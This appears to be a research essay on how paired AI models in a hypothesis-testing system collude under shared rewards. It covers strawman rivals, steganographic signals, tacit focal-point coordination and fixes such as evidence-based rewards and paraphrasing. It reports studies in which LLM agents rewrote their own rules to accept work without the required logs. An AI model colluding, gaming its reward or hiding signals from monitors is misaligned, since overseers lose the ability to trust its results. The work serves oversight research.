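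Selection can favour a weak generator even when the generator's own reward does not. Suppose a builder trains several pairs of models under strictly opposed rewards and deploys the pair whose experiments score highest. In the parabola game, a pair with an honest generator averages 1/4. A pair whose generator offers y = 0 in one round out of three averages 1/2, so the builder picks that pair, even though training penalised its generator for those weak rivals. Fine-tuning both roles on transcripts of successful projects has a similar effect, since the generator learns to propose rivals like those that lost. Builders can avoid this by judging generators on how low they keep the scores of a fixed panel of designers, and designers on their worst score against a fixed panel of rivals.

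A fixed reward, by contrast, does not change which rival the generator prefers. If the generator earns an extra point for submitting its rival in a valid format, it earns that point whether y = 1/2 or y = 0. But the reward is fixed only if strong rivals are as likely as weak ones to meet the format. Suppose a valid submission earns 3 − D and an invalid one earns 0. If the strongest rival has D = 1/4 but is a long program that passes the format check only 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 × (3 − 1/4) = 1.65 on average. A one-line strawman with D = 1 that always passes earns 2.

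### A share of the score

In the simplest case, the system pays both models a project score equal to a share s of D, on top of the contest. The designer then earns (1 + s)D and still wants D as high as possible. The generator earns

−D + sD = −(1 − s)D

Whether a weak rival earns the generator more reward depends on the sign of 1 − s. The next table gives the generator's reward in the parabola game when it moves first and the designer replies with the best experiment. The best experiment scores 1/4 against y = 1/2 and 1 against y = 0.

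| Share s | Reward for y = 1/2 | Reward for y = 0 | Generator prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −1 | y = 1/2 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | y = 1/2 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | −0.1 | y = 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | y = 0 |

Below s = 1, the generator still ranks the rivals correctly, although the two rewards no longer add up to a constant. A shared reward therefore doesn't automatically produce weak rivals, but it shrinks the penalty for offering one from 0.75 at s = 0 to 0.075 at s = 0.9. When the penalty is that small, a slight preference for easy work or a little training noise could determine which rival the generator offers.

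At s = 1 the generator's reward is 0 whatever it proposes, so the reward gives it no incentive to make the effort of finding a strong rival. Above s = 1 its reward is highest for the weakest rival that passes the admissibility check. Before the first measurement, y = 100 is still admissible, and at s = 1.2 proposing it would give the generator a reward of 2,000.

These thresholds assume that each model keeps its role. If the models swap roles every round and weight all rounds equally, any positive share makes it worthwhile for them to take turns proposing strawmen. With s = 0.1, a model that scores 1 as designer and loses 1 as generator earns 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 over two rounds, compared with 0.05 for two honest rounds.

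The exchange can hold without a binding agreement. A generator that switches to an honest rival gains 0.675 in that round but loses 0.825 in the next if its partner does the same. It therefore does better to continue if it gives the next round more than about 0.82 times the weight of the current one and the last round is not known in advance. With no shared reward, the gain and the loss are both 0.75, so a model that gives the next round even slightly less weight than the current one would end the exchange.

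### A bonus for a decisive result

Real bonuses often depend on a threshold that separates decisive results from the rest. Suppose both models receive a bonus b whenever D reaches 1/2. The generator now gains nothing extra from a rival against which the designer can score above 1/2, so it looks for one that allows a score of exactly 1/2.

Among flat lines y = c, the largest squared gap to the parabola is the larger of c², at the centre, and (1 − c)², at the ends. It equals 1/2 at c = 1 − 1/√2 and c = 1/√2, or about 0.29 and 0.71. The designer measures at the ends against the lower line and at the centre against the upper one. In either case the generator earns −1/2 + b, compared with −1/4 for the honest rival, so it does better with the weak rival when b exceeds 1/4. With y = 0 the generator loses a full point, so it does better than with the honest rival only if b exceeds 3/4.

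The designer gains 1/4 + b from the weaker rival, and the generator gains b − 1/4. If b = 0.4, the generator's reward rises from −0.25 to −0.1. Neither model needs to send a message, because a designer that sees y = 0.29 will choose the ends anyway.

The same calculation works for other thresholds. If the bonus begins at a score T above 1/4, the generator colludes once b exceeds T − 1/4. As the threshold for a decisive result falls, a smaller bonus is therefore enough to cause collusion, until the threshold reaches 1/4 and an honest round earns the bonus too. A builder who knew the value of the game could set the threshold at that value and remove the incentive to collude. In a real scientific problem, nobody knows the value in advance, because finding it requires finding the strongest rival.

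Hiding the rival from the designer doesn't help much here. A designer that plays safe runs the balanced experiment, which scores exactly 1/2 against y = 0. A generator that expects this can offer y = 0 and collect the bonus, even though the designer is doing exactly what its builder intended. The threshold is again b = 1/4.

Sharing more of the reward lowers the bonus needed to make a weak rival profitable. If the system pays the generator a share s of D as well as the bonus, the generator's loss shrinks to (1 − s)/4, so at s = 0.9 a bonus of 0.025 is enough. If the system pools the two models' rewards, the contest payments cancel and any positive bonus is enough. One possible repair is to charge the generator b whenever the system pays the designer b for a decisive result, which makes the total reward constant again.

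A threshold bonus produces a less obvious strawman than a proportional share does. The line y = 0.29 fits the data as well as y = 1/2 does and loses by a moderate margin, so a reader looking for absurd rivals will not notice it.

### Rewards for moderate difficulty

Some systems deliberately avoid rewarding a proposer for making its partner fail. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write problems and to solve them. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver made four attempts at each problem, and each attempt that matched the most common answer received a reward of 1. The proposer received 1 if some but not all of the attempts agreed, and 0 if they were all the same (too easy) or all different (too hard). For programming problems, the proposer received 1 if the solver's program passed some but not all of the tests.

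This makes sense for teaching, because a proposer that gained from every failure would do best with unsolvable problems, and the solver would learn nothing from them. But the reward doesn't push the proposer towards the hardest fair problem. The proposer earns the same amount whether two or three attempts agree, while the solver's average rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the proposer can make the solver's work easier without lowering its own reward.

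A rival generator with this kind of reward would have the same freedom. Suppose it earned 1 whenever D fell between 0.2 and 0.8. The lines y = 1/2, y = 0.29 and y = 0.11 allow scores of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.79, so all three would earn the full reward. The rule would exclude y = 0, but within the permitted range even a tiny shared bonus would give the generator a reason to choose a weaker rival.

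Chen and colleagues did see the proposer's problems get harder, from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by step 20. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on a set of competition programming problems. Runs with a frozen proposer reached 93.4% and 56.3% on the first two tasks, so most of the gain there did not depend on training the proposer. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a proposer responds to its reward over time.

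The solver's reward has a different weakness, because it is based on agreement among attempts instead of correctness. In the step-20 example, the solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235. If most of its attempts had contained the same mistake, those attempts would all have earned the reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct errors the model makes consistently.

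### Tirole's supervisor and the price of honesty

Economists have studied a closely related problem. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three levels: a principal who owns the firm, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In its running example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer tests a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

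If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. If payments can be hidden, the worker, who gains from a report with few faults, can share that gain with the engineer, who loses nothing by lying. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the supervisor, here the engineer, is useless and the owner would not hire one. The fixed wage fails for the same reason as a share of s = 1 in the parabola game, where a model that earns the same whatever it proposes will respond to any small gain from elsewhere.

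In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The owner prevents collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for honest reporting as a side deal would. If hiding a fault is worth 10 to the worker, the worker can offer up to 10 for silence, so the owner must offer the supervisor at least 10 for reporting it. In a later version, part of each bribe is lost in the transfer, so the owner can offer less.

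The rival generator takes the supervisor's place here, and the condition is that proposing y = 1/2 must earn it at least as much reward as proposing y = 0.29. This means −1/4 ≥ −1/2 + b, which again gives the threshold b ≤ 1/4. If the shared bonus is 0.4 and the builder can't remove it, he has to add at least 0.15 to the generator's reward for the honest rival. Like the 1986 supervisor, the generator can withhold a strong rival, but it can't present a weak one as strong if the system can calculate the highest score that any experiment would get against that rival. The system can't make this calculation when the rivals are verbal explanations, so the builder doesn't know when to add the extra reward.

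The two models also have no money to pass to each other. Tirole observes that many human coalitions don't either, so they trade favours. Workers refrain from strikes and unrest as a favour to their foreman, and defence contractors give jobs to the officials who dealt with them. Such deals are easiest to enforce when the parties expect to meet again, and he suggests that this is one reason organisations rotate staff and hire outside consultants. Models that swap roles make this kind of deal when they exchange strawmen.

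Tirole also identifies a case in which hidden payments do no harm. If the owner receives a fixed amount and a supervisor who doesn't mind risk keeps the rest, the supervisor bears the full cost of any deal with the worker. Similarly, a generator that earns only −D bears the full loss in reward from every weak rival it offers.

### Two agents that stop checking each other's work

No published experiment has measured how a rival generator responds to a shared bonus. The nearest evidence comes from a game in which two language-model agents review each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) introduced the game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, and Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it and analyse its rewards in *PROVE*.

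Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as finding a bug in a program, and the software keeps a full log of the tools it used. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages can carry only about 1,000 in total, so the complete log never arrives and the rules require both agents to reject.

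Each agent earns 10 points for each of the two verdicts that matches the truth about the work, whether or not anyone saw the evidence. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it blindly earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model that Luo and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting work blindly earned it about 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it as instructed earned about 1.3.

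Across ten models, both agents accepted without the required log at least once in 93.6% of runs. In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, this never happened in the first episode. An agent would follow the rule, learn from feedback that its verdict was wrong, and write a private note for later episodes. One note read, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In the original study, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the tasks, colluded in 82% of episodes on the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison.

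The agents learned all this from feedback in their context, without any training. A rival generator that can read its past scores might do the same. If the record shows that projects earn a bonus after easy rivals and nothing after hard ones, the model can work out that easy rivals lead to the bonus, even if its builders trained it under a strictly zero-sum reward.

However, the game is better evidence about the effect of rewarding outcomes than about the effect of sharing rewards. Each agent earns points for its partner's verdict as well as its own, but blind acceptance would still be the better choice if each earned points only for its own. The agents collude because each separately has the same incentive to accept blindly. Nobody has yet run the game with each agent rewarded only for its own verdict, which would show how much the shared reward adds to the collusion.

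Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, examined what happens when the reward stops. He ran a version of the game with shorter message exchanges on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and saved 15 histories per model once both agents had accepted without evidence twice. He then resumed each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

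| Condition after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that never received it behaved like pairs with wiped memories. After that, the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. When one agent was replaced with a different model while the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. A builder who discovers a shared bonus in a discovery system should therefore remove the bonus and clear the models' records.

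### Paying for evidence instead of outcomes

A natural repair is to penalise agents for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show why this is unreliable. Suppose that accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, and that rejecting earns −1 and +1 respectively. Without evidence, accepting still earns more on average whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty λ has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99. More competent agents require a heavier penalty, so a builder who misjudges p will set the penalty wrongly.

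Fines for strawmen would have a similar problem. If an audit catches the line y = 0.29 with probability q, the expected fine must exceed the generator's gain of b − 1/4. With a bonus of b = 1 and an audit that catches one strawman in ten, the fine must be more than 7.5, and it must grow as strawmen become harder to recognise.

PROVE trains the agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived.

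| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is better without the log, whatever p is, so the builder has no penalty to tune. When the log arrives, a correct verdict earns more than a refusal to check, so an agent can't do best by rejecting everything. A program decides whether the log arrived by comparing the messages' text with the original.

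Luo and colleagues also rewarded each step of an agent's work according to the result that step controlled. For example, a private note earned the same reward as the agent's next verdict. Steps in the agent's own task earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Without this last part, collusion after four rounds of training was 25.0% instead of 8.3%, and task success was 80.8% instead of 86.7%.

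After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, measured in ten-episode runs on ten task sequences the model had not trained on. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When messages were long enough to carry the log and the log arrived, acceptance rates were 92.3% after training and 92.0% before, so the trained agents had not simply learned to reject. They also rejected 70.4% of faulty work, up from 25.0%.

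During these tests the agents still saw the original points and feedback. Because the trained agents rejected more, they were told more than three times as often as the untrained ones that a rejection was wrong. They wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of such messages, compared with 78% before training, and acted on such a note 9% of the time, compared with 72%. Training on evidence can outweigh a misleading reward that the model still sees. The test was small, though. The 1.0% figure is one episode in a hundred, from one model in one environment.

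### Applying the repair to rival hypotheses

The evidence-based reward applies most directly to the admissibility checks, which a program can run much as PROVE's program checks for the log. The system can then reward the generator based on these checks and on −D, regardless of whether the project ended in a decisive result.

PROVE's check can easily detect a missing log because the program has the original to compare it with, but it can't assess the strength of a rival this way because there is usually no original for a missing rival. For example, a log that contains y = 0.29 doesn't show that y = 1/2 was available. The system therefore needs its own search for strong rivals before it can reward strength. Luo and colleagues note that their method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess.

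Another difference is that the reviewing agents could follow their rule only by rejecting everything, while a capable generator can always propose a strong rival. When Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs fitted, agents that had been colluding accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Reading the log then also led to the correct verdict, so following the rule no longer conflicted with earning points. Telling a rival generator to try harder would not have this effect while the shared bonus remained, because it would still lose the bonus by proposing a strong rival.

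The games also differ in which model can stop the collusion. In the reviewing game, either agent can prevent a joint acceptance by refusing. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, both accepted without the log in only 8.5% of episodes, although the untrained agent still accepted without it in 69.0% of its verdicts. In the rival game, an honest designer can't make the generator propose a stronger rival, so the builder has to correct the generator's reward.

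## Hidden signals in the wording of a rival

A generator that benefits from losing usually does not need to send the designer a secret message, because it can openly propose a weak rival. *Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message in text that looks ordinary to anyone without the code. It becomes useful when both models commit in secret and the designer has to guess which rival is coming, or when a judge admits only rivals that look strong and the designer needs to learn of a flaw the judge has missed.

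### What one bit is worth

Suppose both models commit in secret and the generator picks y = 0 or y = 1 at random. (If it always picked the same line, the designer could learn which one and would need no signal.) At any setting x, the squared gaps between the parabola and these two lines are x⁴ and (1 − x²)², which add up to at most 1, so the designer's average score can't exceed 1/2. If the generator sends one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, the designer knows whether to measure at x = 0 or at the ends, and its average score rises to 1.

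The generator needs an incentive to send that bit, because doing so would double its loss under a strictly zero-sum reward. Suppose both models receive a bonus of 2 whenever D reaches 3/4. An honest generator earns −1/4 and never gets the bonus. If it offers one of the two weak lines and the designer guesses where to measure, they get the bonus half the time, and the generator averages 1/2. With the signal, they get the bonus every time, and the generator earns 1.

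The designer reads a sealed rival only after committing, so the rival's wording can't carry this signal. The signal has to be in something the designer sees earlier, such as an advance summary, a justification written for a judge, or the text of the previous rival. A builder who uses secret commitment therefore has to control those texts as well.

The case with a judge mainly concerns rivals written in words. A generator might explain a drug's effect by a mechanism that convinces the judge but fails in one group of patients. A designer that knows which group can run the trial in that group and refute the rival decisively. A signal needs seven bits to identify one group among a hundred. It is only worth sending when the flaw is hard to find. If the rival were a formula, the designer could find the flaw without a signal by calculating the gap at every setting.

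### The precedent of cooperative rationalisation

Researchers have measured a case in text classification in which a shared reward produced a code. In *cooperative rationalisation*, a method that Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola published in 2016, a selector network picks a few words from a text and a predictor network infers the text's label from those words alone. Training rewards both networks for correct labels. The selected words should explain the label. For example, if "pretty gross" is enough to show that a beer review is negative, those words are probably part of the reason for the label.

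The method fails if the selector works out the label itself and encodes it in its selection. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor can then infer the label from the word's position, whatever the word means, so both networks get their full reward even though the selected words don't explain the label.

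Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code in reviews of beers' appearance. When they limited the selector to short extracts, the original method tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so the selector could use some colours to mark positive reviews and others to mark negative ones. The method labelled 76.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the whole text.

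To prevent this, they added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when the predictor succeeds and the third network fails. If the selector passes on only a code, the informative words remain in the leftover text, so the third network can predict the label and the selector loses reward. On the colour-word task, adding the third network to an improved selector raised accuracy to 80.4%, with selections such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

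The improved selector also received a label predicted by a classifier with access to the full text. This made a code easier to form because the selector no longer had to determine what to transmit. The table compares the selectors on two sets of beer reviews. The first two columns are for reviews covering several aspects of a beer, with the selector limited to 10% of the words, and the last is for reviews of appearance alone.

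| Selector | Predictor's accuracy | Selected words that match people's markings | Accuracy from the left-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.05% | 86.14% | 74.6% |
| Original, with third network | 83.45% | 86.54% | 73.2% |
| Given the label guess | 87.10% | 68.37% | 85.8% |
| Given the label guess, with third network | 86.16% | 85.67% | 73.6% |

The label guess improved the predictor's accuracy but made the explanations much worse. Anyone who looked only at the two networks' shared score would have preferred this version. The third network restored most of the explanations' quality but lowered accuracy by about one point. It made little difference to the original selector, which showed less sign of a code in these tests.

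These experiments used small recurrent networks, before large language models became standard for such tasks. The selector and predictor had the same objective, whereas a rival generator has at least one reward that opposes the designer's. The results show that optimising a shared reward can produce a code without anyone planning it, but not how often a code would form between models whose rewards partly conflict.

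### What followed the third network

*Have We Learned to Explain? (2021)* later proved that when the label contains no noise, a selector can encode it by choosing at most one feature of each example. If training also rewards selecting fewer features, it favors this one-feature code.

The third network can also miss a code. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, construct four film reviews in which every selected passage occurs in one positive and one negative review, so the passage alone doesn't indicate the label. The selector picks each passage for only one of the two classes, which lets the predictor label every review correctly. The leftover text also occurs once in each class, so the third network can do no better than chance. This example rules out a general guarantee that the third network will detect a code, though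 Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that such cases are likely in practice.

Their own design adds an adversarial selector that tries to make the classifier mislabel pictures. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky, and the cooperative selector shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands. The adversary can show the sky from a picture of a boat, and a classifier that relies on this code will answer "island". Because the classifier doesn't know which selector sent the extract, it learns to answer "don't know" when an extract could come from either class, so the cooperative selector has to send something informative.

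Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records, with a classifier trained to accept only men. The selector could reveal one feature of each person and was penalized for revealing sex. Without pressure from the adversary, it revealed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier recovered each person's sex from that choice. When the researchers required the classifier to resist the adversary at least 90% of the time, the selector went back to revealing sex openly. A heavier penalty stopped that too, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. The protection depends on the adversary being about as capable as the cooperative selector, and on the features not being distributed very unevenly between the classes. *Neural Concept Verifier (2025)* builds on the same framework.

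*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that a predictor can treat meaningless fragments as evidence even when the selector hasn't encoded a signal in them. A predictor trained on random extracts containing about 10% of each beer review reached roughly 95% accuracy in training. One trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same extracts, so the extracts contained little real information about the label. The 95% accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that memorisation played a large part. Liu and colleagues then trained an attacker to find fragments that flipped the predictor's answer, and trained the predictor to treat those fragments as uninformative. The selected text agreed with human markings better than the standard method's did in all nine comparisons on beer reviews.

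A discovery system could adapt the adversarial selector to sometimes send the designer a false signal. In the parabola game, a designer that follows the code scores 0 whenever the signal points to the wrong experiment. If a share f of the signals are false, it averages 1 − f, compared with 1/2 if it ignores them. Half the signals would therefore have to be false before following the code stopped helping the designer, and the adversary would first have to learn the code.

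### Secret collusion and strategic confinement

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) divides each agent's objective into a main goal and conditions on how it may reach that goal. Agents have an incentive to collude secretly when colluding and violating the conditions helps them achieve the goal better, and they are penalised for the violation only if they are caught. In the rival game, the goal could include a shared bonus, and the conditions could include penalties for strawmen. Penalising every strawman that an auditor recognises removes the incentive to propose open strawmen, but makes a rival with a secret flaw comparatively more attractive.

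According to Motwani and colleagues, this doesn't require an intention to deceive, since optimising a badly specified objective can be enough. The agents do need shared knowledge of which hidden messages are possible and how to write and read them. Two models might acquire it by each choosing the most obvious code, much as they might choose the same weak rival without any message. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Despite Instructions* that current language models can form covert channels even when their instructions forbid disclosure.

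Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that restricting a channel until hardly any information gets through may not limit the harm from hidden signals. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill it sends to its owner. If the customer can't close this channel, Lampson advises reducing how much information it can carry.

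That advice works well against an ordinary program, which isn't designed to leak the most damaging fact first, but strategic agents can choose what to leak. If both agents already recognise that one question matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, they only have to send the answer. Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is merely compression, which the classical theory already allows for. He replies that the agents' choice of what to compress is new, because they can use a very small channel to send whatever does the most harm.

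He gives three conditions, any one of which would allow a limit on information to support a conclusion about harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge to agree on which harmful fact matters.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The parabola game shows why the last condition needs care. A designer that reads the signal correctly three times out of four receives only about 0.19 bits per round, yet its average score rises from 1/2 to 3/4, which is half the gain from a perfect signal. Schroeder de Witt says that bounding the harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the decisive fact.

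His paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. His pessimism about closing hidden channels is most convincing for agents that exchange free text or use many tools, but a rival hypothesis can pass through a much narrower interface. Even Lampson's problem can be solved in simple cases, where the customer writes the bill and the service owner can only accept or reject it.

### Paraphrasing the rival

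A separate model can paraphrase the generator's text before the designer reads it, which makes signals that depend on particular words, punctuation or sentence order less reliable. Schroeder de Witt notes that no known steganographic scheme has a principled guarantee against a monitor that deliberately alters the messages. Comparing the designer's choices with and without paraphrasing also helps test for hidden signals.

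Motwani and colleagues still consider paraphrasing insufficient, because the meaning of a message can vary and so carry a signal. They also report that paraphrasing often reduces task performance. Small changes of wording can alter a scientific prediction. If a paraphraser changes "lowers blood pressure by at least ten points" to "lowers blood pressure by about ten points", a fall of twenty points counts against the rival instead of supporting it. The system should therefore calculate D from a locked, runnable version of the rival and paraphrase only the accompanying explanation.

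### Templates, equations and code

A fixed template leaves less room for a signal than free prose. For straight lines, the generator could submit only the numbers a and b in y = a + bx, and the system could write the description. This is similar to the solution to Lampson's problem, in which the customer writes the bill.

The digits of a and b can still carry a message, because y = 0.5 and y = 0.5000001 are practically the same line. Rounding a and b to steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1 leaves 441 possible lines, which limits each submission to about 8.8 bits. Rounding to whole numbers would allow fewer bits but exclude y = 1/2, the strongest rival. The balanced experiment would then guarantee a score of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the hypothesis would look better tested even without collusion. The template must therefore be fine enough to express strong rivals.

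Equations and programs give the generator more ways to hide a signal than a pair of numbers does. It can write the same line as y = (1 + x)/2 or y = x/2 + 1/2, and a program can also contain comments, variable names and instructions that never affect the result. To limit such signals, the system can convert equations to a standard form. It can run programs and give the designer only their predictions, rounded and in a fixed order, which are all the designer needs to calculate D. Human readers can still receive the explanation, as long as the designer doesn't see it before a later round.

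Many rival hypotheses can't be reduced to numbers so easily. If the generator proposes a causal explanation of a disease, someone has to translate it into predictions. A language model that does this could preserve a hidden signal from the original text or introduce one of its own.

### Signals in the choice of rival

Rewording a rival hypothesis can't remove a signal carried by the generator's choice of rival. A faithful paraphrase of y = 0 still describes y = 0, and a paraphrase that turned it into y = 1 would change the hypothesis under test. In cooperative rationalisation, the selector could pass on the label through which words it selected, even though it could not write any of its own.

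Sending such a signal can have little effect on the score. Suppose the generator uses an openly proposed rival in one round to signal a sealed one in the next, offering y = 0.49 to signal y = 0 or y = 0.51 to signal y = 1. The best experiment scores 0.2601 against either of these open rivals, compared with 0.25 against y = 1/2, so sending the bit raises the experiment's score by only about 0.01. An auditor who looked at the first round would see a nearly optimal rival, and a template precise enough to distinguish the two lines would not prevent the signal.

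The system can make hidden signaling harder by asking the generator for several rivals of almost equal strength and picking one at random. The generator then can't control which hint the designer sees, unless it puts the same hint in every rival. The system can also clear the designer's memory between rounds, so that the generator can't use one rival to signal what a later one will be.

Requiring strong rivals reduces what a hidden signal can achieve even if it gets through. Against the rival y = 1/2, the designer scores the same whether it measures at the centre or at the ends, so a signal about where to measure doesn't help it. The one-bit signal was useful only because the system had accepted y = 0 and y = 1 as rivals. If a builder can calculate how strong a rival is, rejecting weak rivals gives more protection than rewording them.

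## Agreeing on weak rivals without any message

A hidden signal helps the designer only when the designer can't otherwise predict which weak rival the generator will propose. If both models produce y = 0 before y = 1, the designer can prepare for y = 0 without a signal.

### Obvious hypotheses as focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. An option tends to stand out if it lies at an extreme or in the middle, or if it is the only one that has or lacks some property.

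Hypotheses can stand out in the same ways. "No effect" is the only hypothesis with no relationship between the variables, and it lies midway between a rise and a fall. A discarded textbook theory is also easy to think of, and textbooks usually describe the experiment that refuted it. For example, the textbook test of phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, is to weigh a metal before and after burning it. The theory could even pass the admissibility check if the stored data contained no such weighings. In other cases the focal rival is the first alternative any model would name, such as the placebo effect in a drug trial.

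Focal points matter most when both models commit in secret, because a designer that sees the rival first can respond to it. In the parabola game, measuring only at the ends scores 1 against y = 0 and 0 against y = 1, while the balanced experiment scores 1/2 against either. The designer expects to score higher by measuring at the ends whenever it thinks y = 0 is more likely than y = 1. If the generator offers y = 0 in 70% of rounds and y = 1 in the rest, measuring at the ends averages 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the balanced experiment.

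The generator also has to predict which experiment the designer will choose. Suppose both receive a bonus of 1 when D reaches 3/4, and the designer either measures at the ends or runs the balanced experiment. Offering the weak rival, y = 0, then earns the generator 0 if the designer measures at the ends and −1/2 if it runs the balanced experiment, compared with −1/4 for offering the honest rival. The weak rival is therefore worth offering only if the designer measures at the ends more than half the time.

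### How often two habits coincide

Suppose there are ten weak rivals, each of which loses badly to a different experiment. The designer prepares for one of them and the generator proposes one. If both choose at random, they have a 10% chance of choosing the same rival.

Now suppose each model picks the same favourite with probability 0.7 and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, so that each of those has a probability of 1/30. The models match with probability

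0.7² + 9 × (1/30)² = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50

A shared favourite thus raises the match rate from 10% to 50% without any communication. If each model picks the favourite with probability 0.9, the rate rises to 81%.

If the models have different favourites, they match only 5.6% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A designer with information about the generator's habit can do better than 50% by always preparing for the generator's favourite. This succeeds in 70% of rounds and doesn't require any change in the generator.

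### Matching answers across language models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than twenty language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Depending on the instructions, the model had to pick any option, guess a partner's choice, or try to match the partner's choice. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

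The researchers measured coordination by multiplying the match rate by the number of options. A score of 1 means answers match at the rate expected by chance. With five options, a score of 2 means two answers match 40% of the time. The table gives average scores for people, three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The models all have 70 to 72 billion parameters.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
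|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess the partner's choice | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Match the partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess the partner's choice | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Match the partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick any option" rows are the most relevant to a rival generator. The models matched about twice as often as chance even though nobody had mentioned a partner, while people matched only slightly more often than chance. Asking the models to match raised their scores by much less than it raised people's. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared tendencies, so a high match rate between two models is poor evidence that either was trying to coordinate.

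Models from the same family gave less varied answers, so they matched more often than a mixed group of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly outperformed the mixed group at guessing and matching.

The models sometimes favored different options than people did. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, the start of a new millennium, when they had to guess a partner's choice. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. Models also commonly chose whichever option came first. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option anyway, and giving it more room to reason did not improve its coordination. If a discovery system shows both models the same ordered list of candidate rivals, the first one would give them a focal point. The builder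 can remove that focal point by shuffling the list separately for each model.

Instructions can also create focal points. The Qwen models' matching score on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80 when the prompt placed them and their partners in the same city as the human participants. Giving the designer and the generator the same long description of a research field might similarly lead them to produce the same rivals, though nobody has tested this.

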